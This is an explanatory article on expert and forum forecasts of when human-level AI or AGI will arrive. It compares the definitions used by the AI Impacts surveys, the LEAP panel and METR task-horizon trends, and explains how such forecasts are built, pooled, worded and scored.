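# When human-level AI will arrive: expert and forum estimates, and what answers like "decades", "centuries" and "we don't know" convey

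## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is stated

Human-level AI is a general term for artificial intelligence that matches people across most of the work they do. Researchers, professional forecasters, company heads and members of online forums publish estimates of when it will arrive, which people in the field call timelines. These estimates differ by as much as centuries. Some people name a year, others give a loose span such as "decades", and others decline to give any figure.

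All three kinds appear in the IEEE Spectrum feature *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (June 2017), for which the magazine asked a group of technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, answered that computers would match people by 2029 in the areas where people were still ahead. The economist Robin Hanson expected it to take about a century if engineers learned to copy a working brain in software, and two to four centuries if they did not. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, said it would be a while before anyone could answer the question as a whole.

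We can't judge how informative a forecast of human-level AI is without knowing what event it refers to. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, asked the same question as Kurzweil, changed it to when machines would be recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans, and he put that well over a hundred years away. Kurzweil had not mentioned consciousness, so part of the gap between their dates comes from forecasting different events.

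### The competing definitions

Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences about two events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines the first, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, full automation of labor (FAOL), has arrived when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In both questions, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore work where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption.

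Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more popular term, but its meaning is less settled. The science journalist George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term began in technical papers and that its meaning has since slipped. One careful definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry figures and skilled forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports answers from April and May 2026, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent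 human labor. But a footnote to the same report defines AGI differently, as beating the *top* human on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

Other writers use different thresholds. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* counts as AGI any AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy also used the term HLMI, but its rough definition was very different from the survey's and would have included a machine that cost 10,000 times as much as the worker it matched.

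| Target | What the machine must do | Physical work | Most it may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Beat human workers at every task | Counts | Less than human workers |
| FAOL, Grace and colleagues | Beat human workers in every occupation | Counts | Less than human workers |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | Beat the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of useful non-physical tasks, in every primarily non-physical occupation | Does not count | Five times human labor |
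| HLMI, Open Philanthropy | Match the median paid worker in 95% of listed US occupations, after six months' training or less | Counts | 10,000 times the human worker |
| AGI, Astral Codex Ten | Be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Does not count | No limit |

If AGI is defined loosely enough, some researchers think it has already arrived. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, using a definition that required only the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 22.3% of them said that AGI already exists.

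### One trade, several dates

These targets can be reached years apart. Suppose that by 2032 software can do every desk job better than the best professionals, but that no robot can wire a house until 2040. The 2040 date is based on a survey by Grace and colleagues, in which researchers in October 2023 expected the wiring of a new home to be 17 years off, while they put most of the survey's 39 tasks within ten. LEAP's AGI can then arrive in 2032, because its definition leaves out electricians, who work mainly with their hands. HLMI and FAOL cannot arrive before 2040, because "every task" and "any occupation" both include wiring a house.

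Even for desk work, the LEAP and HLMI dates can differ because of cost. Suppose the firm pays an estimator $40 an hour to price jobs, and a system prices them better for $150 an hour. The system is under LEAP's cost ceiling, which would be $200, but it fails the HLMI test because it costs more than the estimator. The firm would have little reason to buy it.

Machines may be able to do a job years before they are used to do it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it measurably changes the economy. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. The report also describes FAOL as requiring deployment, although the survey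 itself asks whether machines *could* be built. Astral Codex Ten gives even odds that it will take less than ten years to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that does half of them.

None of this explains the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. In December 2024, respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2042 but of FAOL only by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The two dates should be close, since a machine that can do every task in an electrician's day can presumably do the electrician's job. Grace and colleagues, who had found a similar gap in earlier rounds, do not know its cause. Perhaps people picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or forecast adoption instead of feasibility despite the instruction. If so, respondents were forecasting something other than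 the event defined in the question, and even a listener who knows the official definition does not know exactly what the date refers to.

### A forecast is a spread over years

Forecasters don't know the year, so a full forecast is a probability distribution that assigns a probability to every year and to "never". It is easiest to read as a running total, which gives the chance that the event has happened by 2030, by 2040 and so on. The median date is the year when the running total reaches 50%. The quartiles are the years when it reaches 25% and 75%, and half of the probability lies between them.

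The forecast in Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Someone who hears only the median, 2034, misses how wide that range is. The author thinks there is a one-in-four chance that AGI comes at least seven years before the median, and a one-in-four chance that it comes more than eleven years after, with no limit on how much later. Another forecaster might have the same median but quartiles at 2032 and 2036, and the two would disagree on whether to prepare for AGI by 2027.

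The distribution is also lopsided, as most AI timelines are, because arrival could be a century away but cannot come before today. The forecast probability averages about 3.6% a year between 2027 and 2034, and about 2.3% a year between 2034 and 2045. In a distribution with a long tail to the right, the most likely year usually comes before the median, so "my most likely year" and "my median" are different claims. People rarely say which they mean in public statements. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, now says 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years. Without a probability attached, a listener cannot tell whether either answer was a median, a most likely year or an early possibility.

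Surveys build the curve from a few points. AI Impacts gets three from each respondent, each pairing a year with a probability. Half of the respondents are given probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supply the years; the others are given years and supply the probabilities. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then average the curves. The two formats should give the same result, but Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years when the probabilities were fixed and in 34 when the years were fixed.

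A median year can also depend on a condition. LEAP first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. It then asked for the year, supposing that this happens. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, and the year of even odds later than 2050. Percentages can be misread too. Experts predicted that 23% of panelists would say a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI in 2030. The organizers presented this predicted vote share as a probability, then corrected the wording after a commenter pointed out the mistake in November 2025 on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's forum announcement.

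### Prior, bit and likelihood ratio

How much a listener learns from an answer depends on the probabilities they assigned beforehand, which are called their prior. If a plumber promises to come between eight and four, a customer with nothing else to go on gives each of the eight hours a one-in-eight chance. This is an ignorance prior, which spreads probability evenly because there is no reason to favor any hour. A customer who has seen this plumber arrive after two o'clock on most past visits starts with a different prior and will be less surprised to hear "this afternoon". Nobody has promised a window for the arrival of human-level AI, so anyone who wants to spread the probability evenly must first choose a period, such as fifty years or a thousand.

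Bits measure how much an answer narrows the possibilities. Suppose a key is in one of eight equally likely drawers in a house, and four of the drawers are in the kitchen. "It's in the kitchen" carries one bit because it rules out half the possibilities. Naming the drawer carries three bits because it halves the possibilities three times. "It's somewhere in the house" carries none because it rules nothing out. In general, an answer carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the total probability the listener had given to the possibilities that remain.

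That sum assumes that the speaker is right. Often the listener has to treat the answer as evidence, and then the useful quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the answer is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. If a neighbor takes an umbrella on 80% of the days when it later rains and 20% of the days when it doesn't, seeing the umbrella has a likelihood ratio of 80 to 20, or 4, in favor of rain. If the chance of rain looked like 20% beforehand, the odds were 1 to 4. Multiplying by 4 makes them even, so the chance is now 50%. If the neighbor carried an umbrella every day, the ratio would be 1 and the chance would stay at 20%.

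The same test applies to people who talk about AI. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. His date could still be right, but a listener should ask how likely he would have been to say "soon" if he privately thought arrival was further off.

### Scoring a forecast once the date has passed

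A forecast that gives a probability and a date can be scored. The most common rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the question *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* closed with the answer "No". A forecaster who had said 10% would score 0.01, one who had said 50% would score 0.25, and one who had said 90% would score 0.81.

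Because the error is squared, forecasters get the lowest, and so best, expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes there is a 30% chance can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying 30%, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by saying zero. Another rule, the logarithmic score, gives a penalty of log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Putting 90% on the wrong side brings a penalty of 3.3 bits, and putting 100% there brings an infinite one.

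One result is weak evidence about a forecaster, since events given a 10% chance do sometimes happen. Over many questions, a judge can check calibration, meaning whether about one in ten of the events that a forecaster gave 10% happened. A forecaster who publishes only a median date for AGI has given a 50% chance that it arrives by that year, and will score 0.25 whether or not it does. The score for a quartile date depends on the outcome. The 25% in Astral Codex Ten for AGI by the end of 2027 will score about 0.06 if AGI has not arrived by then and about 0.56 if it has.

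A forecast of "decades" can't be scored until someone attaches years and probabilities to it, and "we don't know" can't be scored at all. Such answers are common among prominent people. When FutureSearch, a forecasting company, set out to chart how researchers' predicted dates had moved, it observed that most famous people in AI make no specific prediction and that those who do seldom update it.

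### Four views of the date

Some people think a date can be estimated by pooling experts' answers. Each researcher sees part of the field and makes different errors, so combining many answers should cancel some of those errors and give a usable median with a range around it.

Others think human-level AI is a few years off, because AI's measured abilities are rising fast and it now helps build its successors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported in November that people who fear a takeover by superintelligent AI used to think the worst danger was perhaps a decade away but now think it will come within the next few years.

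In 2017, Hanson and Brooks argued that human-level AI is decades or centuries away. People who hold this view think that something essential is missing and that nobody can predict when it will be discovered. Playtech reports that 52.4% of researchers in the Cybernews poll also said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, though many of those polled expected AGI within five years.

Some, including Puri, say that nobody can tell when human-level AI will arrive. The event has no precedent, and Grace and colleagues, who run the largest surveys, concede that there are no established methods for making such judgments well. Astral Codex Ten partly agrees, saying that nobody knows how fast AI will speed up its own development, but still gives quartiles.

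## What AI researchers and expert panels estimate

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of AI experts when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Only 170 people answered, and two of the four groups had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, so the respondents may have taken human-level AI more seriously than most researchers did. Since 2016, AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has asked a much broader group a similar question.

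Grace and colleagues make a modest case for asking AI researchers when human-level AI will arrive. Researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, so they are in a good position to make educated guesses. Each guess may be poor, but the average of many can still be fairly accurate because guesses that are too early offset those that are too late.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already relying on a guess about the future. When there is no trustworthy model, Grace would rather the government use the guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. But Grace calls the survey's numbers rough estimates, and thinks they are often a better reason to start a more careful analysis than to act on the exact figures.

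### How the survey produces a date

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could find contact details for who had published in the previous year at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The 2016 and 2022 rounds had covered only NeurIPS and ICML. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, to avoid especially attracting people who worry about AI. AI Impacts also paid respondents about $50 and sent several reminders.

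AI Impacts keeps its survey short by putting most questions to a random share of the respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have held similar views, so a large difference between their answers probably comes from the questions.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the raw answers from 2023. Among respondents who filled in the years, the median answers were a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Among those who filled in the probabilities, the medians were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40.

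The curve that AI Impacts fits to these three points is a gamma curve, which starts at 0% on the day of the survey and climbs toward 100%, often with a long, slow final stretch. The curve has two settings: one changes its shape, and the other stretches or squeezes it along the time axis. A computer searches for the pair of settings that makes this sum as small as possible:

(*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *q*₂)² + (*p*₃ − *q*₃)²

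Here each *p* is a probability from the respondent and each *q* is the height of the curve in the same year.

The curve has only two settings, so it usually can't pass through all three points, and sometimes it misses one badly. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. Adamczewski refitted the answers with flexible curves that match every point, and the pooled result changed only slightly.

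The last step is to average the curves year by year. If one researcher's curve gives a 20% chance by 2040 and another's gives 60%, the pooled chance by 2040 is 40%. The survey's median date is the year when the pooled chance reaches 50%. Averaging the years themselves would not work, because respondents can name a year as far ahead as they like. Adamczewski found that the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the plain average was 1,310 years because a few people had entered enormous numbers.

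Averaging probabilities also has a drawback, because the result barely reflects how confident the extreme answers are. Forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%. If the first forecaster says 0.1% instead, the average drops only to 5.05%. Some statisticians prefer to multiply the two forecasters' odds and take the square root, which gives about 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Adamczewski could not use that method here because many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% in any given year that they would pull the pooled figure to that extreme.

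### The dates since 2016

AI Impacts carried out the latest round in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. The number in the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the number of people in the analysis. Portfolio (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL |
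|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2059, later recalculated as 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The estimated date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. The larger pool of respondents in 2023 does not seem to explain the 13-year shift, since Grace and colleagues found that authors from the four added venues held similar opinions to authors from the original two. They also compared people who had received the same form of the question in both years, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

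Forecasts of narrower achievements moved much less than the forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL). In both 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay. The expected dates for these tasks moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The expected date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier over the same period.

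Part of the reason is that the estimated probability of a distant event rises slowly over time, so a small change in probability moves the median date a long way. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the 2023 FAOL forecast, the pooled probability took 59 years to climb from 20% to 50%, or about half a percentage point a year. If everyone had raised their estimates by five points, the median date would have been about ten years earlier. A shift of several decades in a forecast like this can therefore reflect a fairly small change in people's estimates.

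The pooled date also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI and of FAOL. The middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years for HLMI and from 20 to 200 years for FAOL. Adamczewski found one large cluster of researchers who thought FAOL almost impossible by 2080 and by 2100, and another who thought it almost certain by those years. Averaging these clusters gives a middling probability that few of the researchers hold.

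Researchers may not realize how divided they are. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Forty-four percent answered "not much", and only 10% answered "a lot". The larger sample in 2023 made the average more precise but didn't bring individual forecasts closer together.

AI Impacts also estimates a date indirectly, by asking researchers how long they have worked in their area of AI and what share of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. If a researcher thinks the area has covered a fifth of the distance in five years, it would need another twenty years at the same speed. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, close to the pooled forecast of 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. The calculation assumes a steady pace, but 60% of respondents said that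 progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there.

### What a change of wording does

Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years when asked about fixed years, and within 17 years when asked in the other format. Grace and colleagues report that asking about fixed years also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

Estimates for the job of retail salesperson show how strong the effect is. Some respondents estimated the probability that machines would be able to take over the job within 20 years, by 2043, and their median answer was 50%. Others estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, and about 85% of them answered 20 years or less. If the wording made no difference, only about half of the second group would have given that answer.

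Grace and colleagues do not know which version of the question gives more accurate answers, so they weight the two equally. The 2047 date for HLMI is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057. That gap is larger than the 13-year change that made the 2023 round newsworthy. But AI Impacts has used both versions in every round, so comparing rounds is safer than relying on any single date.

The second effect of wording, the gap between HLMI and FAOL, is even larger. In 2023, one group estimated the chance of HLMI within 20 years, and the median answer was 30%. Another group estimated the chance of FAOL over the same period, and the median answer was 2%.

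Part of the gap could arise because people picture physical work only when they read about occupations, but another survey question suggests that this isn't the full explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Their answers fell most often in the category of computer and mathematical work, followed by science, healthcare, management, and the arts and media. Most of these jobs involve little manual labor.

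The questions leading up to the full automation of labor (FAOL) forecast may have pushed its dates later. Respondents in that group first had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of another occupation that would be hard to automate. The high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) group skipped these steps but, unlike the FAOL group, was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues mention both differences but can't say how much either matters.

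A less charitable explanation is that many respondents did not think the question through. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether they expected jobs to remain unautomated for generations after AI could do everything better than people. For much of that time, AI would be doing AI research better and more cheaply than humans. Respondents seemed to thezvi to have assumed that life would go on at its normal pace.

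The gap is a serious problem for anyone who quotes a single number. A journalist who writes that researchers expect human-level AI by 2042 has picked the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question. The other is 56 years later. Adamczewski found that reports of the 2023 survey used the HLMI result far more often than the FAOL result, so the public has mostly heard the earlier date.

Adamczewski combined the two sets of answers, which for the 2023 data gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He advises people to quote the first and last dates but not the middle one, and if possible to add how much the experts differed. For 2048, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Combining the answers stops people from choosing the date they prefer, but it doesn't correct for experts misunderstanding the question. If most of the FAOL group was forecasting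 when companies would adopt the machines, then the 2073 date is also partly a forecast of adoption.

### Objections to the survey

Critics often say that AI researchers have no training in forecasting, and Grace and colleagues agree. They note that experts in other fields have often forecast poorly, and that the researchers they surveyed have no unusual skill at it as far as anyone knows. In the AI Impacts replies to critics, Grace goes further and says that the individual forecasts must be fairly inaccurate on average because they are so widely spread.

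The average can be good even if most of the individual answers are bad, but only when the errors differ from person to person. The wording of a question pushes most answers in the same direction, so surveying another 20,000 researchers would not remove that error. Grace and colleagues accept that wording effects make even the pooled answers an unreliable guide. They recommend using the answers alongside trends in computer hardware, economic analysis and the views of skilled forecasters.

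Another objection is that the people who replied may not be representative. When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter wrote that a 15% response rate left a lot of room for bias. Researchers who were not worried about AI might never have opened the survey, and they might have answered it differently. Grace replied that 15% is normal for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. About 95% of the people who answered the first question in 2023 reached the end, so few people quit when they reached the questions about risk.

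Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as the whole group. This is a good answer to the charge that worried people inflated the risk figures. It is weaker evidence about the dates, because excitement about AI could draw researchers to the survey even if they weren't worried about it.

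The most useful evidence about the dates is where respondents studied. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than others did, but they were only 84% as likely as the average researcher to take part. Correcting for this would make the pooled date slightly earlier. Grace admits that AI Impacts has not eliminated response bias, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether reluctant respondents give different answers. Such a test is more useful now that the response rate has dropped, to 10% in 2024.

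The survey probably also includes too few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems, which AI Impacts acknowledges, according to Portfolio. The survey finds respondents through their publications at the six venues, where those companies now publish less. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives some idea of the effect. In August and September 2025, the three interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more skeptical that AI progress would become explosive.

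If the same division exists across the field, a survey with more company researchers would produce earlier dates. It is unclear whether those dates would be more accurate. Company researchers can see systems that the public can't, but they also work for, and often own part of, businesses that benefit when people expect rapid progress. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how large the division is.

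The survey results are also slow to appear. The December 2024 answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues still gave 2047 in their review as the median from the most recent large survey, although AI Impacts had collected the newer answers more than a year earlier. Grace replies that journals are slow and expensive, and that AI Impacts released the 2023 results more than a year before the journal published them. That is true of the 2023 results but doesn't explain the delay in releasing the 2024 ones. Since the HLMI date once moved by 13 years in little more than a year, a reader in September 2026 had good reason to doubt that researchers still estimated 2042.

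### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP avoids some of these problems because it surveys its panel monthly and does not rely on AI experts alone. It also surveys superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and members of the general public, whose views belong with the other surveys of non-experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the aim as finding out what these groups believe about AI and why.

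The panel can also ask the same people the same question twice. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. AI Impacts draws up a new list of authors for each round, so a change in its results may come from a change in who answered. LEAP matches each person's answers across rounds, so the Forecasting Research Institute can be sure that people changed their minds, though 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

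The panel's dates for AGI come from its eighth survey (Wave 8), which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The experts gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, their median year was 2050, with quartiles at 2039 and 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

Without that assumption, the experts' answers work out to a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

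LEAP's question depends on the judgment of a majority of its panel because there is no accepted test for AGI. Even with a written definition, somebody has to decide whether a system outperforms skilled professionals in hundreds of occupations, and LEAP leaves that to its panelists. They are therefore forecasting when most of them will agree that a system meets the definition. If a system met it in 2041 but half of the panel remained unconvinced until 2045, the correct answer would be 2045. An impressive product could also convince a majority before it met the definition.

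Predictions about votes are easy to misreport, as LEAP's organizers found when they presented the 23% predicted vote share for the "rapid" scenario as a probability. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and that everyone else will choose a slower one, sees no chance that most panelists will call progress rapid. Another expert might see a 23% chance that everyone will choose the rapid scenario and a 77% chance that nobody will. That expert's average prediction is also a 23% share, but in this case 23% is also the probability that most panelists will choose the rapid scenario. A reader who sees only the 23% can't tell which of these the panelists had in mind.

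According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the forum user titotal published a full explanation of the error, which the organizers have since corrected. The 80% in Wave 8 doesn't have this error, because the panelists estimated the probability of a definite event, a majority vote before 2100.

LEAP's date is surprisingly late compared with the one from AI Impacts. The LEAP experts' median year for AGI is 2050, even assuming that the vote happens, while the AI Impacts date for HLMI is 2042. LEAP's AGI should be easier to reach than HLMI, because its definition leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. The panelists also answered more than a year later, after AI had improved further. Some of the difference could come from the wait for a majority to agree, and some from the panel, which includes economists and policy researchers as well as people who build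 AI. The gap doesn't show that AI researchers became more cautious between the two surveys.

By contrast, Playtech reports that in a more recent Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers (October 1 to 9, 2026), 24.3% expected AGI within two years and another 19.4% in three to five years. A further 22.3% said that it already exists, so about two-thirds expected AGI within five years or thought it was already here. Only 3.9% said that nobody could ever build it. The poll was small, asked people to choose a period without giving a probability, and used a much looser definition of AGI than LEAP's.

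## The view that it is a few years away: trend models, forecasting sites and forums

People who expect human-level AI within a few years usually extrapolate from measurements of what AI can already do. They point out that the length of the tasks AI systems can finish on their own has doubled many times since 2019, and that the doublings now come faster. AI research is largely software work, so systems that can carry out long software projects could take over much of the research that produces better systems. Progress would then depend much less on how fast people can work, and the abilities that AI still lacks might follow quickly. A forecaster who accepts this argument only has to estimate when AI will be able to do AI research, rather than when it will be able to do every job.

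### From a trend to a date

Most of the measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the task horizon. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, they fit an S-shaped curve that estimates its chance of success on a task from the time a human expert would need (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% task horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is one half. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may work for only ten minutes.

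Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. To get a date from these numbers, a forecaster has to choose a horizon that would count as arrival. Suppose it is one work-year, or about 2,000 hours. The wait is then

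months = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

Here 2,000 divided by 27 is about 74, which takes 6.2 doublings to reach. At 3.6 months each, the doublings take about 22 months, which gives September 2028. But METR (2026) had found a doubling time of about seven months in its original data, which covered 2019 to 2025. At that pace, the same 6.2 doublings take about 43 months, which gives June 2030.

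Requiring AI to complete a five-year project rather than a one-year project adds only about eight months to the wait at the faster pace. Most of the disagreement among people who use this method is therefore about whether the fast doubling will last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its data in January 2026, put recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Its author expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027 because companies had been rapidly raising their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and they can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share of their computing budget. METR's November figure shows no sign of the slowdown yet.

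The starting point is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, so the measurement error equals 13 months of progress at the current pace. Long tasks are the main problem. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the human time for the rest.

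Cotra's own forecast shows how easily a noisy estimate can sway someone. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. A few weeks later, the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came out, and Cotra decided that the January forecast had been much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, which is close to that forecast.

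Doubling the task horizon may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the growth before 2025 may have been easier than later growth. This doesn't explain the recent growth, because the best models had already reached about an hour by March 2025, and Fithian found that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling.

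### From long software tasks to human-level AI

The calculation gives the date when AI will be able to do a year-long task of the kind METR tests. The most disputed step in the argument is the claim that such an AI would be human-level or would soon lead to human-level AI.

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the differences that METR's own researchers listed: a computer can score every task, nobody else is involved, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes seldom do lasting damage. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace most knowledge workers. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a 50% success rate is a low standard and that software development is not general intelligence. A system with a 16-hour horizon in software might still be unable to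 watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly.

Replacing the disputed 50% bar with an 80% one would delay the projected date by about seven months at the current pace, as long as both horizons keep growing at the same rate. Claude Mythos Preview, the model Marcus was writing about in May 2026, had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success. According to Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, it reached about 4 hours at 80%, which is two doublings less. Much of the economy needs better than 80%, though, and Marcus points out that there are no data for 95% or 99%.

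Naam's main objection, that AI agents handle much shorter tasks in real research work than METR's data suggests, is harder to answer. In late 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI agents complete the tasks their own researchers give them. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. An estimate extrapolated from METR's data is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, which would delay the date by about a year and a half at the current pace. But Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had implied, and if that continues, the delay will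 be far longer.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. The estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete with a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if agents are getting further with long tasks but still often fail short ones. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and their choices may have changed as the agents improved.

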